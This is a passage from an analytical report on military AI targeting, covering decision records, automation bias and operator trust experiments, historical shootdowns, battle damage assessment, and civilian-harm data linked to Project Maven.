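| Decide: Col. Baird | Summary and harm estimate opened at 02:40, intercept not opened; strike approved for 07:00 | Two sources agree, and waiting costs us little. |

Before approving the strike, the colonel can see that the case for it consists of two trucks and one intercept, that nobody has looked inside, and that the database entry is years old. A careful commander would ask which warehouse the intercept referred to.

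An investigator can see from the record who knew what, and when. Ortega accepted more false alerts on the condition that someone check each one. Holm did check, but the colonel relied on the intercept without opening it. The investigator can also see that the detector would not have flagged the site at the old cutoff of 90, so lowering the cutoff was one cause of the strike. The investigator cannot determine from the record alone whether anyone was negligent, but can use it to decide whom to question and about what.

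An engineer can run version 4.2 on the same image to confirm the score, then erase the trucks to see whether the score drops. If the trucks were delivering flour, the engineer can also use the image as a new example to improve the detector.

Buijsman's standard suggests testing such a record by crossing out the detector's score and checking whether the remaining reasons still support the decision. If Holm had written only "high score," no reasons would remain. In the actual record, the trucks and the intercept remain, although Holm looked at those trucks only because the detector had marked them.

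The record shows that the image was on Holm's screen for four minutes, but not that Holm was looking at it. It gives the detector's score, but an engineer would have to investigate why the score was so high. People who expect an inquiry may also write whatever reason will sound best later. The automatic entries are a partial check on this, because it is hard for someone to maintain that they studied the intercept if the log shows that nobody opened it.

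### The February 2024 strikes

On the night of February 2–3, 2024, the US attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack in Jordan killed three Americans. That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision "to identify where there might be threats." One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few meters away, according to his family. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identified as al-Rawi.

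Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A CENTCOM spokesperson replied that there had been a comprehensive internal investigation and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process." But the spokesperson also said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. So by its own public account, the command could not establish afterwards what part AI had played.

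The two statements are compatible if "no indication" means only that the files did not mention AI. How strongly this suggests that AI wasn't used depends on how often the files would mention it when it was. Suppose AI helped to find 80 percent of the targets that night. If the files mentioned AI in only one in ten of those cases, there would still be a 78 percent chance that AI had helped to find a target whose file didn't mention it. If they mentioned it in 95 percent of those cases, the chance would fall to about 17 percent. The lower figure is probably too low, because Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian-harm assessments and reports that they have not examined the technology behind target selection.

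Moore's statement does not show what role computer vision played in this strike either, because it described the operation as a whole. Computer vision may have found some targets and only confirmed others that analysts already knew about. Airwars therefore says only that it appears to have found the first case in which the US accepted killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

Even proof that AI had helped would not show that AI caused the death. Al-Rawi does not seem to have been the intended target. Software might have correctly identified a militia's car while a person failed to notice someone standing near it. Investigators would need to know whether AI had marked the car, whether it had contributed to the estimate of civilian harm, and what the last person to check the scene could see. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert terrain like that of western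 Iraq. That would matter a great deal if the staff had relied on Maven alone to identify the car, but not if Maven had played no part.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, has since created a standard label for intelligence products that AI generates. The label would help investigators if it stayed attached to the information in the decision record. But if an analyst copies a finding onto a briefing slide without the label, the commander may never learn that AI was involved.

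### Secrecy and workload

A command may refuse to tell the public what AI contributed to a strike for reasons of secrecy, but secrecy doesn't explain why the command itself doesn't know. Some explanations are kept secret for good reason. Martens and colleagues note that a counterfactual can expose a bank's private income threshold, and a targeting system has the same problem. An enemy who learns that a detector flags a site only when it has a certain antenna will remove the antenna.

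A force can reduce this problem by giving different people different parts of the record. An investigator with a security clearance could see all of it. The family could learn whether AI had helped identify the target, whether a person had checked it against another source and what the inquiry concluded, without learning the cutoff or which satellite took the image. The condolence letter that al-Rawi's family received in January 2025 did not even describe the circumstances of the strike.

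Armed forces may still prefer to share less. According to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, their voluntary transparency measures will probably focus on giving operators a general understanding of how a system works, without fully addressing accountability. This focus is understandable because a force also fights better when its operators understand their systems.

Writing short reasons for approved strikes would add little work. If each of the four owners in the sample record had spent 30 seconds per target on their reasons, the 85 targets of February 2024 would have taken less than three hours of staff time. The roughly 2,000 targets that Maven reportedly helped to strike in the first 96 hours of the Iran war would have taken about 67 hours, shared among many people.

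Keeping the reasons meaningful is harder. Under pressure, people will paste the same sentence into every record, which would turn the record into the kind of check box that Wood fears. To catch this, a supervisor could compare a random sample of records with the underlying evidence. If one record in ten contained a pasted reason, a sample of 20 would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one. When troops are under fire, an owner may have to act first and write the reason later. The log should show when they wrote it, because someone who already knows how a strike turned out may remember their reasons differently.

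## How explanations change operators' trust

An operator who reads an explanation still has to decide whether to follow the system. More trust helps only when the system is right, though developers often hope that explanations will make people trust AI more. If a detector has misidentified flour trucks as rocket carriers, an analyst will make a better decision by doubting it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

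Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behavior. An analyst who distrusts the detector may follow it anyway because she has 72 seconds and no other source. A colleague who trusts it may still check every alert because his orders require it.

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by watching what people do with advice, and the two measures can give different results. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn and colleagues compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with members of the public. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets scored 0.61 for trust in AI and the public 0.59. Yet after receiving advice, the cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public did.

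What people trust a system to do also matters. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use the word "trust" for four qualities: being reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Wood imagines an AI that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but does not check for nearby civilians. An officer could rightly trust it to find vehicles but distrust its guidance on whether to strike.

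Calibrated trust depends on how likely the system is to be right in each case. A calibrated operator would accept most of the detector's alerts on a road full of rocket carriers but check every alert on a road where carriers are rare, so no fixed level of trust would suit both roads. To measure calibration, researchers therefore have to give people both right and wrong advice and see whether they respond differently.

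Making a system more accurate does not remove automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a detector is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and analysts catch six of the errors, so four remain in the final decisions. A better detector is wrong in only three cases, but the analysts have stopped checking its results and catch none. The final decisions then contain three errors, only one fewer than before.

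### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Two military disasters often serve as examples of opposite errors in trusting computers. The crews of Patriot air defense batteries are said to have trusted theirs too much when they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, which is roughly right. The crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* is said to have trusted theirs too little when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but what happened there was more complicated.

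Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts them. In it, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft." Aegis tracked the plane, and people had to identify it.

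The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after a crew member first misreported the climbing plane as descending. Three others on watch supported the claim, though investigators could not tell whether they had done so independently. The crew of at least one other US ship nearby had the same information and read it correctly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*.

Nobody has fully explained the error. *The Vincennes Incident* examines whether the crew confused the track numbers that the computers had assigned to the airliner and to another aircraft. If so, someone could have asked for the wrong plane's altitude and received an accurate answer. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first told the public the airliner was diving, which the investigation later corrected.

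The crew also believed a misleading reading when an operator picked up a radio code that intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the plane was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had pointed the equipment at the airport area, and its range setting did not follow the target automatically, so it may have caught another aircraft's signal. In the seven minutes that the airliner was in the air, the crew accepted a misleading reading and misreported a correct one, so it is hard to say that they trusted machines too much or too little.

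A short explanation on the display, showing where the code came from and whether the plane was climbing, might have helped with both errors. Crowe recommended looking into a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large display. However, he doubted that the altitude report was decisive, because the captain was fighting Iranian boats, the approaching plane did not answer warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide.

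Patriot divided the work between human and machine differently. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer's description of "automated operations" with a human override. When a battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, Patriot batteries were in automatic mode and would fire at an incoming threat unless someone stopped them, Breaking Defense (2017) reported. That shootdown and a second Patriot incident killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated aid, made worse by a habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

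John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system." The second incident supports him. According to Breaking Defense, a battery shot down a US Navy F-18 after the Army had already introduced measures to put humans firmly in control. Two of the 11 Patriot launches in the war hit allied aircraft.

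*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) attributes the contrast to the two services' training and procedures, which favored the system in the Army and the human in the Navy. It defines an error of commission as following a wrong output, as happened at the Patriot batteries, and an error of omission as failing to act because no alert appeared. Press reports describe similar overconfidence in Maven before the Minab strike. An explanation that only made operators trust the system more might have helped with the airliner's altitude, but it would have made the F-14 error and the Patriot shootdowns more likely.

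### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from nine countries who had taken an identical test in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group had attended university and was no older than 25. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practiced five times without time pressure and learned after each round whether they were right.

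Participants then completed ten timed rounds, each with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. After answering, they usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. Eight of the nine conditions combined three factors: whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice.

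The main comparison covered only the AI advice given in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
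| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages about advice look small because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the cadets changed about one in twelve of their answers to match it, while the public changed nearly one in five. This is good evidence that the cadets resisted bad advice better. They were also better at recognizing aircraft, and the public did barely better than chance in practice. But the difference in following wrong advice remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and trust in AI.

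The similar rates of failing to follow correct advice are much weaker evidence about algorithm aversion. The advice was correct in about half of the 516 rounds, or 258. If cadets did not switch answers in 229 of those, or almost 90 percent, it was probably because most had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If their first answers were right as often as during practice, that would account for about 199 of the 229 cases. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

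The cadets changed their answers more often when they learned that the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when they learned it was still in testing (4.6 percent). The matched public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). The overall rates in the study's summary statistics are higher, at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact levels.

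The cadets in this experiment adjusted their reliance to a claim about testing, even though both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but a supplier's assurance that a detector is "extensively tested" could likewise change how much a real targeting staff relies on it, whether or not the tests took place in conditions like theirs.

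Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but they cannot prove it. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and exposure to AI grew greatly in the three years between the surveys. The cadets were students earning a little course credit, and no one's life depended on their answers. The design also could not detect errors of omission. The most important limitation for understanding explanations is that participants learned something about the adviser but never why it gave a particular recommendation.

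### Knowing about AI and trusting it

The public sample came from a larger experiment, in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults. They expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. After AI advice, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the middle group to beginners who know enough to feel confident but not enough to see a system's limits.

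The curve shows only how often people switched, so a low rate could mean good judgment or stubbornness. There is some evidence of good judgment, since accuracy among people with the least confidence in their own ability rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. But few respondents knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about it correctly, so the curve is less certain at the expert end.

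Telling people that the AI was well tested raised the rate at which they changed their answers by only about 1.7 percentage points. The effect was mostly among people who already trusted AI more than average. Those who trusted it less changed their answers at similar rates whatever they read about its testing. Good test results may therefore be least persuasive to operators who are wrongly skeptical.

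Officers with decades of service may think differently from students and civilians. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology in a fictional war against a major power and rated the technology from strong distrust to strong trust. The descriptions varied in nine respects, including the technology's precision and autonomy, who regulated it and how many civilians died.

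On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust was 0.68 when humans and software shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with the highest number reducing trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. Whether an adversary such as China had also adopted the technology made no clear difference.

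These officers seem to have considered more than a machine's accuracy. A heatmap that shows why a detector marked a truck would not address their concerns about civilian harm or outside oversight. But Lushenko measured what officers said, not what they did with a recommendation. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." That officer might still approve a machine's targets when time is short. The descriptions also gave the number of civilian deaths, which nobody can know before a strike.

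### Experiments that vary the explanation

US Army researchers have used simulations to test explanations of particular recommendations. Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that recommended plans, some of them poor. When the display included the agent's reasoning, participants were better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, and their workload did not increase. They also trusted the agent more.

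In another simulation, by Julia Wright and colleagues (2016), participants guided a convoy while an agent suggested route changes, about a third of which were wrong. Showing the agent's reasons made people less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. But when the researchers also showed how recent the agent's information was, acceptance of wrong suggestions rose again, perhaps because the extra detail was hard to interpret. Similarly, putting a date beside every source may only add clutter unless analysts know what to do about an old date, such as ordering a new image.

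Civilian experiments are less encouraging. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers when checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. For example, it is easy to trace a highlighted path and see whether it crosses a wall. By the same logic, an analyst can check the explanation "this vehicle looks like a rocket carrier" against a sharp picture of the vehicle shown next to it. The analyst mostly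 can't check a list of feature weights this way, because looking at it doesn't reveal whether 40 points for the trucks is too many.

According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, the most effective designs get people to question an output and verify it independently, while explanations that are simplistic or take too much effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests, including some in healthcare, in which even experts in the task often struggled to notice and recover from an AI's mistakes.

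### When an explanation helps and harms at once

An average can hide the harm caused by explanations. Suppose analysts disagree with a targeting system in 60 cases, and the system is right in 40 of them and wrong in 20. The force then adds an explanation to each recommendation.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts correctly switch to the system's answer (40 cases) | 24 | 32 |
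| Analysts correctly refuse to switch (20 cases) | 15 | 10 |
| Correct final answers (60 cases) | 39 | 42 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 5 | 10 |

With the explanation, the analysts' accuracy rises from 65 to 70 percent, an improvement a supplier could truthfully advertise. But the explanation has mainly made them more likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. They now accept 80 percent of the right recommendations, up from 60 percent, and 50 percent of the wrong ones, up from 25 percent, so they accept ten wrong recommendations instead of five. They have also become slightly worse at telling good advice from bad, as the gap between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 35 to 30 percentage points.

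The explanation prevents eight wrongful refusals and causes five wrongful acceptances, so it does more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 1.6 times as bad as refusing a right one. For a planned strike, a wrongful refusal may mean an extra hour of surveillance, while a wrongful acceptance may kill the workers in a food warehouse. A wrongful refusal could be the worse error if the system recommends holding fire and rockets are about to launch.

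The result also depends on how often the system is right when people disagree with it. If it were right in only 30 of the 60 cases, the same changes in behavior would add six correct switches but lose between seven and eight correct refusals, so accuracy would fall. A force could therefore adopt an explanation because it improved decisions in tests on easy images, then find that it makes them worse in dust or at night. The force should report how often operators accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones, for each set of conditions in which it plans to use the system.

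### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to limit automation bias is to have people record their own answer before they see the machine's. The West Point and nine-country experiments cannot show whether this works, because all participants answered first.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ways of presenting AI advice to 199 people who were choosing ingredients for healthier meals. In one version, people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. In two others, they had to wait for it or ask for it. Together, these versions reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation at once. People gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced acceptance of wrong advice the most, so a military that chooses displays by operators' preferences may choose one that does less to prevent this error.

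Deciding first can also make people resist good advice. In an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording an answer first did not slow them down. In the invented targeting example, a similar effect would undo some of the eight gains as well as some of the five losses.

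None of these people were choosing targets, and targeting has an extra difficulty. An analyst often sees an image only because the software has flagged it, so even with the score hidden, she knows it was flagged as a possible target. A force could mix unflagged images into the queue and show her the software's result only after she has recorded her own judgment. But if half of the images were unflagged, she would have twice as many to study. There may be time for that before a planned strike, but not in a cell trying to make 1,000 decisions an hour.

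### Humans as handlers

Wood would build trust mainly through long experience with a system. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, he develops his earlier comparison with combat dogs into a proposal for the whole life of an opaque system. People would become its "handlers" rather than its "users," and they would start working with it before deployment.

Handlers would take part in the system's training, learn what data it received, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would judge whether using the system at that moment was safe and lawful, and could halt a strike if it was not. Afterward, they would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. Wood argues that this would also clarify who is responsible, because a handler answers for the system as a dog's handler answers for the dog.

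One strength of the proposal is that trying to break a detector teaches an analyst where it fails, which a general course on AI doesn't. Hawley's remark about Patriot suggests how dangerous a poorly trained crew can be. The proposal also gives the person who takes the blame some control over the system. If the force keeps the name "handler" but drops the handler's part in training and power to halt a strike, it will have created another moral crumple zone.

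Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. A fault in one networked AI can spread to many weapons at once, whereas a frightened dog errs alone. Handlers may also grow too attached to the machines. He cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot, even though armed forces buy such robots partly to spare soldiers that kind of risk. Wood still wants handlers to see the system as a collaborator while remembering that it is replaceable and not an agent, a balance he expects to remain difficult.

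It is less clear how familiarity would produce *calibrated* trust. Wood concedes that dog owners who trust their dogs are not necessarily good at predicting their behavior, and that some technical knowledge is also needed. If failures are rare, experience can also lead people to trust a system too much. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and got so comfortable that he missed exits while busy with emails and calls. They also cite a study in which drivers who started with a more capable system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. A handler could make the same mistake after a detector is updated.

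A shortened training program might be worse than none, and a force that wants handlers quickly will be tempted to stop training them at about the point where they feel confident. In the nine-country experiment, people moderately familiar with AI were the most likely to switch to the AI's answer. Their predicted rate of switching was 29 percent, compared with 19 percent for the least familiar and 22 percent for the most familiar. The experiment measured familiarity with AI in general, not with a particular system, so the result is only a warning about shortened training.

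Another difficulty is the number of operators. A dog has one or two handlers, while every US combatant command uses Maven. Most of Maven's operators cannot help train the software, let alone a commercial language model that a supplier trains for many customers. A force could appoint a few handlers for each system and have them warn everyone else, but ordinary analysts would then rely on the handlers' familiarity with the system and would still need the reasons for each warning explained in a form they could use.

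Wood calls the proposal a sketch and offers no test data. He accepts that explanations might help an experienced handler but might also give a false sense of security and dull the handler's intuition. He leaves the question to research on real teams. Researchers could test it by giving handlers and ordinary operators the same mix of right and wrong recommendations, with explanations for half of each group, and counting how many of the right and wrong ones each group accepts.

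## How decision records are used to correct the system

Handlers and ordinary analysts can learn from a system's mistakes only if they hear about them. After a strike, a force has to deliberately report any mistakes to both the people who can change the system and those who rely on it, and it can start from the decision record.

### From one mistake to a correction

Suppose the trucks outside the warehouse were delivering flour, and the strike killed the drivers. Sgt. Holm, the analyst in the invented record, had accepted the alert and written down why. Analysts' reasons for rejecting alerts matter just as much, because a rejection doesn't always mean the detector was wrong. An analyst might reject an alert because the building is a bakery, because it holds rockets but stands next to a house where 40 people are sleeping, or because the image is too blurred to tell. An engineer repairing the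 detector needs to know about the bakery because the detector misidentified it. The sleeping neighbors are a good reason not to strike, but they don't show that the detector was wrong about the rockets.

After the strike, staff assess what the weapon hit. If they learn about the flour, someone has to trace the error to its source.

| Source of the error | What an investigator might find | Possible fix | Who can make it |
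|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Nobody had confirmed the database entry since 2017 | Correct the entry and look for others as old | The agency that keeps the database |
| Model | The detector scores covered flour trucks like rocket carriers | Retrain it on images of both | The supplier |
| Interface | The entry's date was two clicks away from the score | Put the date beside the score | The supplier, at the military's request |
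| Procedure | An officer lowered the cutoff without adding analysts | Raise the cutoff or add staff | That officer or a superior |
| Judgment | The colonel approved the strike without opening the intercept | Retrain, reassign or discipline the colonel | The colonel's superior |

One strike can have all of these causes. An engineer can separate them by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the case. If the warehouse still scores 84 after the engineer corrects the database entry, the entry did not affect the score, though it may still have persuaded Holm. An inquiry that examines only the colonel's actions would leave the old entry and the detector's weakness in place for the next analyst.

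The people who notice a problem usually can't fix it. Holm can't retrain the detector, and the supplier can't edit an intelligence agency's database. Each report therefore needs an owner with the authority to fix the problem, and a deadline for fixing it or explaining why not.

Some fixes are slow because they require more training images. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labeled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven. A force might have only 30 pictures of flour trucks. While it collects more, it can warn analysts about the error or raise the system's confidence cutoff in the affected district.

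Engineers then have to test the fix, and small tests are easy to pass by luck. Suppose the old detector wrongly marks 20 percent of flour trucks. In a test with 20 trucks, it would make four mistakes on average, but it would have about a 21 percent chance of making two or fewer. A new version that was no better could therefore appear to have halved the error rate. With 100 trucks, the chance of this is below 1 percent. The engineers should also repeat the old tests, since a detector that has learned to ignore covered trucks may start to miss covered rocket carriers. This work needs staff, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons systems.

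Finally, someone has to tell the operators what changed and where the system still fails. Otherwise, a successful repair can make their trust less accurate. For example, if half of the detector's truck alerts used to be right and 90 percent are right after the repair, analysts who don't know about the change may keep dismissing alerts they should now follow.

Ignoring a reported error does more lasting damage. If an analyst rejects the same flour depot ten times, giving a reason each time, and then sees it on the list again, she will reasonably conclude that nobody reads the reasons. She may start to distrust good alerts too, or paste in the same sentence to save time. Either way, engineers lose the information they need for the next repair. By contrast, when soldiers told Maven's developers that the system had trouble with changing weather, the developers worked with them on a solution.

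### What battle damage assessment can reveal

US doctrine divides battle damage assessment into three phases. They were designed to find out whether an attack worked, so they can detect a mistaken target only indirectly.

| Phase | What staff assess | A clue that the warehouse held food | How the error can escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical damage | Whether the weapon hit and what it destroyed | No secondary explosions, which stored rockets might have caused | A weapon that lands exactly on the wrong building counts as a hit |
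| 2. Functional damage | Whether the target can still do its job | The enemy has lost no rockets, but the town has run short of bread | Staff who rely on the target folder may report that a rocket store is out of action |
| 3. Target system | Whether the enemy's wider system is weaker | Rocket fire continues unchanged after strikes on ten supposed stores | Staff can't tell which of the ten were mistakes |

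Staff can often complete the first phase within hours, using drone video or footage from the weapon's own camera. The later phases need more intelligence and time. A force that strikes hundreds of targets a day may have little beyond the first phase for many of them, and so know little more than that its weapons landed where it aimed them.

Counting civilian casualties is separate from assessing damage. Britain's Iraq Inquiry found that a January 2001 British military paper on targeting and damage assessment did not describe how to determine the number of civilian casualties after an attack. US forces now have a procedure for this, but it starts from a report that civilians were harmed. If nobody survives to report the harm, or the survivors don't know whom to contact, the strike may remain recorded as a success.

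### Why the log can mislead

A hypothetical example shows how inaccurate a log can be even if nobody falsifies it. A system proposes 1,000 targets, and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers reject 60 of the wrong targets and 80 of the correct ones. The force strikes the remaining 860 and fully assesses a quarter of them.

| | Wrong targets | Right targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
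| Rejected | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Struck | 40 | 820 | 860 |
| Struck and fully assessed | 10 | 205 | 215 |

An official who divides the 10 known errors by the 860 strikes will report an error rate of 1.2 percent, because this method counts the 645 strikes that nobody reviewed as correct. The true rate is 40 out of 860, or 4.7 percent.

Dividing the 10 errors by the 215 assessed strikes gives the correct error rate for strikes, 4.7 percent, but only because the assessed strikes are typical. Staff may find it easiest to assess isolated military sites with clear video, where mistakes are rare. If they had found only four errors among the 215, the same calculation would have given 1.9 percent. The system's own error rate is higher, at 10 percent, because reviewers removed most of the bad targets before the strikes. If a force dismissed the reviewers because few strikes went wrong, the number of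 mistaken strikes would soon rise sharply.

The log can also show a lower error rate when assessment gets worse. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and about 5,000 afterward, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Suppose the invented force strikes five times as many targets with the same number of assessors. They could then examine only 5 percent of strikes, so the error rate in the log would fall from 1.2 to about 0.2 percent, although the true rate had not changed. In real forces, the number of assessors may even fall. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that US Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team had shrunk from ten people to one.

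If engineers treat all 140 rejected targets as errors by the model, they will be right about 60 and wrong about 80. They may also treat the 850 strikes with no known error as correct, although 30 of those were wrong. The log would then mislabel 110 of the 1,000 cases. The system got only 100 wrong, so the engineers would be correcting it with answers less accurate than its own. Most of the wrong labels would make the system more cautious, which may save some civilians but would also train it to overlook real rocket carriers.

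Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described a similar difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court can learn whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. Targeting has an advantage over bail because a rejected building is still standing. A force can keep watching some of the 140 sites, chosen at random, and find out what is in them. Finding out what was in a building is often harder after it has been bombed.

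Random selection would help with the strikes too. If the 215 assessed strikes were a random sample with 10 errors, the force could estimate that the true rate was between about 2.5 and 8 percent, a wide range that still rules out 1.2 percent. The force would have to assess some strikes that nobody has complained about, which is hard to justify to a busy commander until someone explains that errors in those strikes could otherwise be missed.

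### Maven's published accuracy

Few figures on Maven's performance are public, and the best-known ones are old. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson's book reports that the first generation was less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent.

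Computer vision has improved a great deal since these 2024 figures, so they can't show how well Maven worked in the 2026 war with Iran. Even for 2024, a single rate of correct identification doesn't measure how often the software marked harmless objects, how much faster it worked, or whether an analyst using Maven did better than the analyst or the software alone.

Differences in performance between places are more useful than averages. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked against green jungle instead of dusty ground. A correction that works in one country may therefore do nothing in another, so engineers need to know where and in what conditions each error occurred.

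Records can also show that a system is overconfident. In 2021, according to Air Force Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was correct about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90 percent. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Engineers can detect this fault only if they know the correct answer in each case, and in a war the force may not have made the assessments needed to establish it.

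### Barisha and the Somalia study

One of the few strikes publicly tied to a specific Maven detection took place near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound, Shabibi writes, when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat, who told NPR they were driving home from work at an olive press.

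Maven correctly detected a vehicle at Barisha, and the raid would appear as a success in a log that recorded only whether the software had found vehicles. The important questions were who was in the vehicle and whether they were a threat, which a vehicle detector can't determine. The software may have drawn attention to the car when nobody had time to learn more about it. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The public did not learn of Maven's part in the raid until Manson's book appeared in 2026, so for years outsiders had no reason to ask how the detection had affected the commander's decision.

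In a study for Airwars, Shabibi also looked for a wider pattern by comparing alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived at the country's Baledogle air base in December 2017. Bot Mutiny reports the counts from the version that The Intercept published.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
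| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. If strikes had stayed as deadly as before, the 153 strikes in the later period would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but there were so few strikes in the earlier period that a difference of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in four even if nothing had changed.

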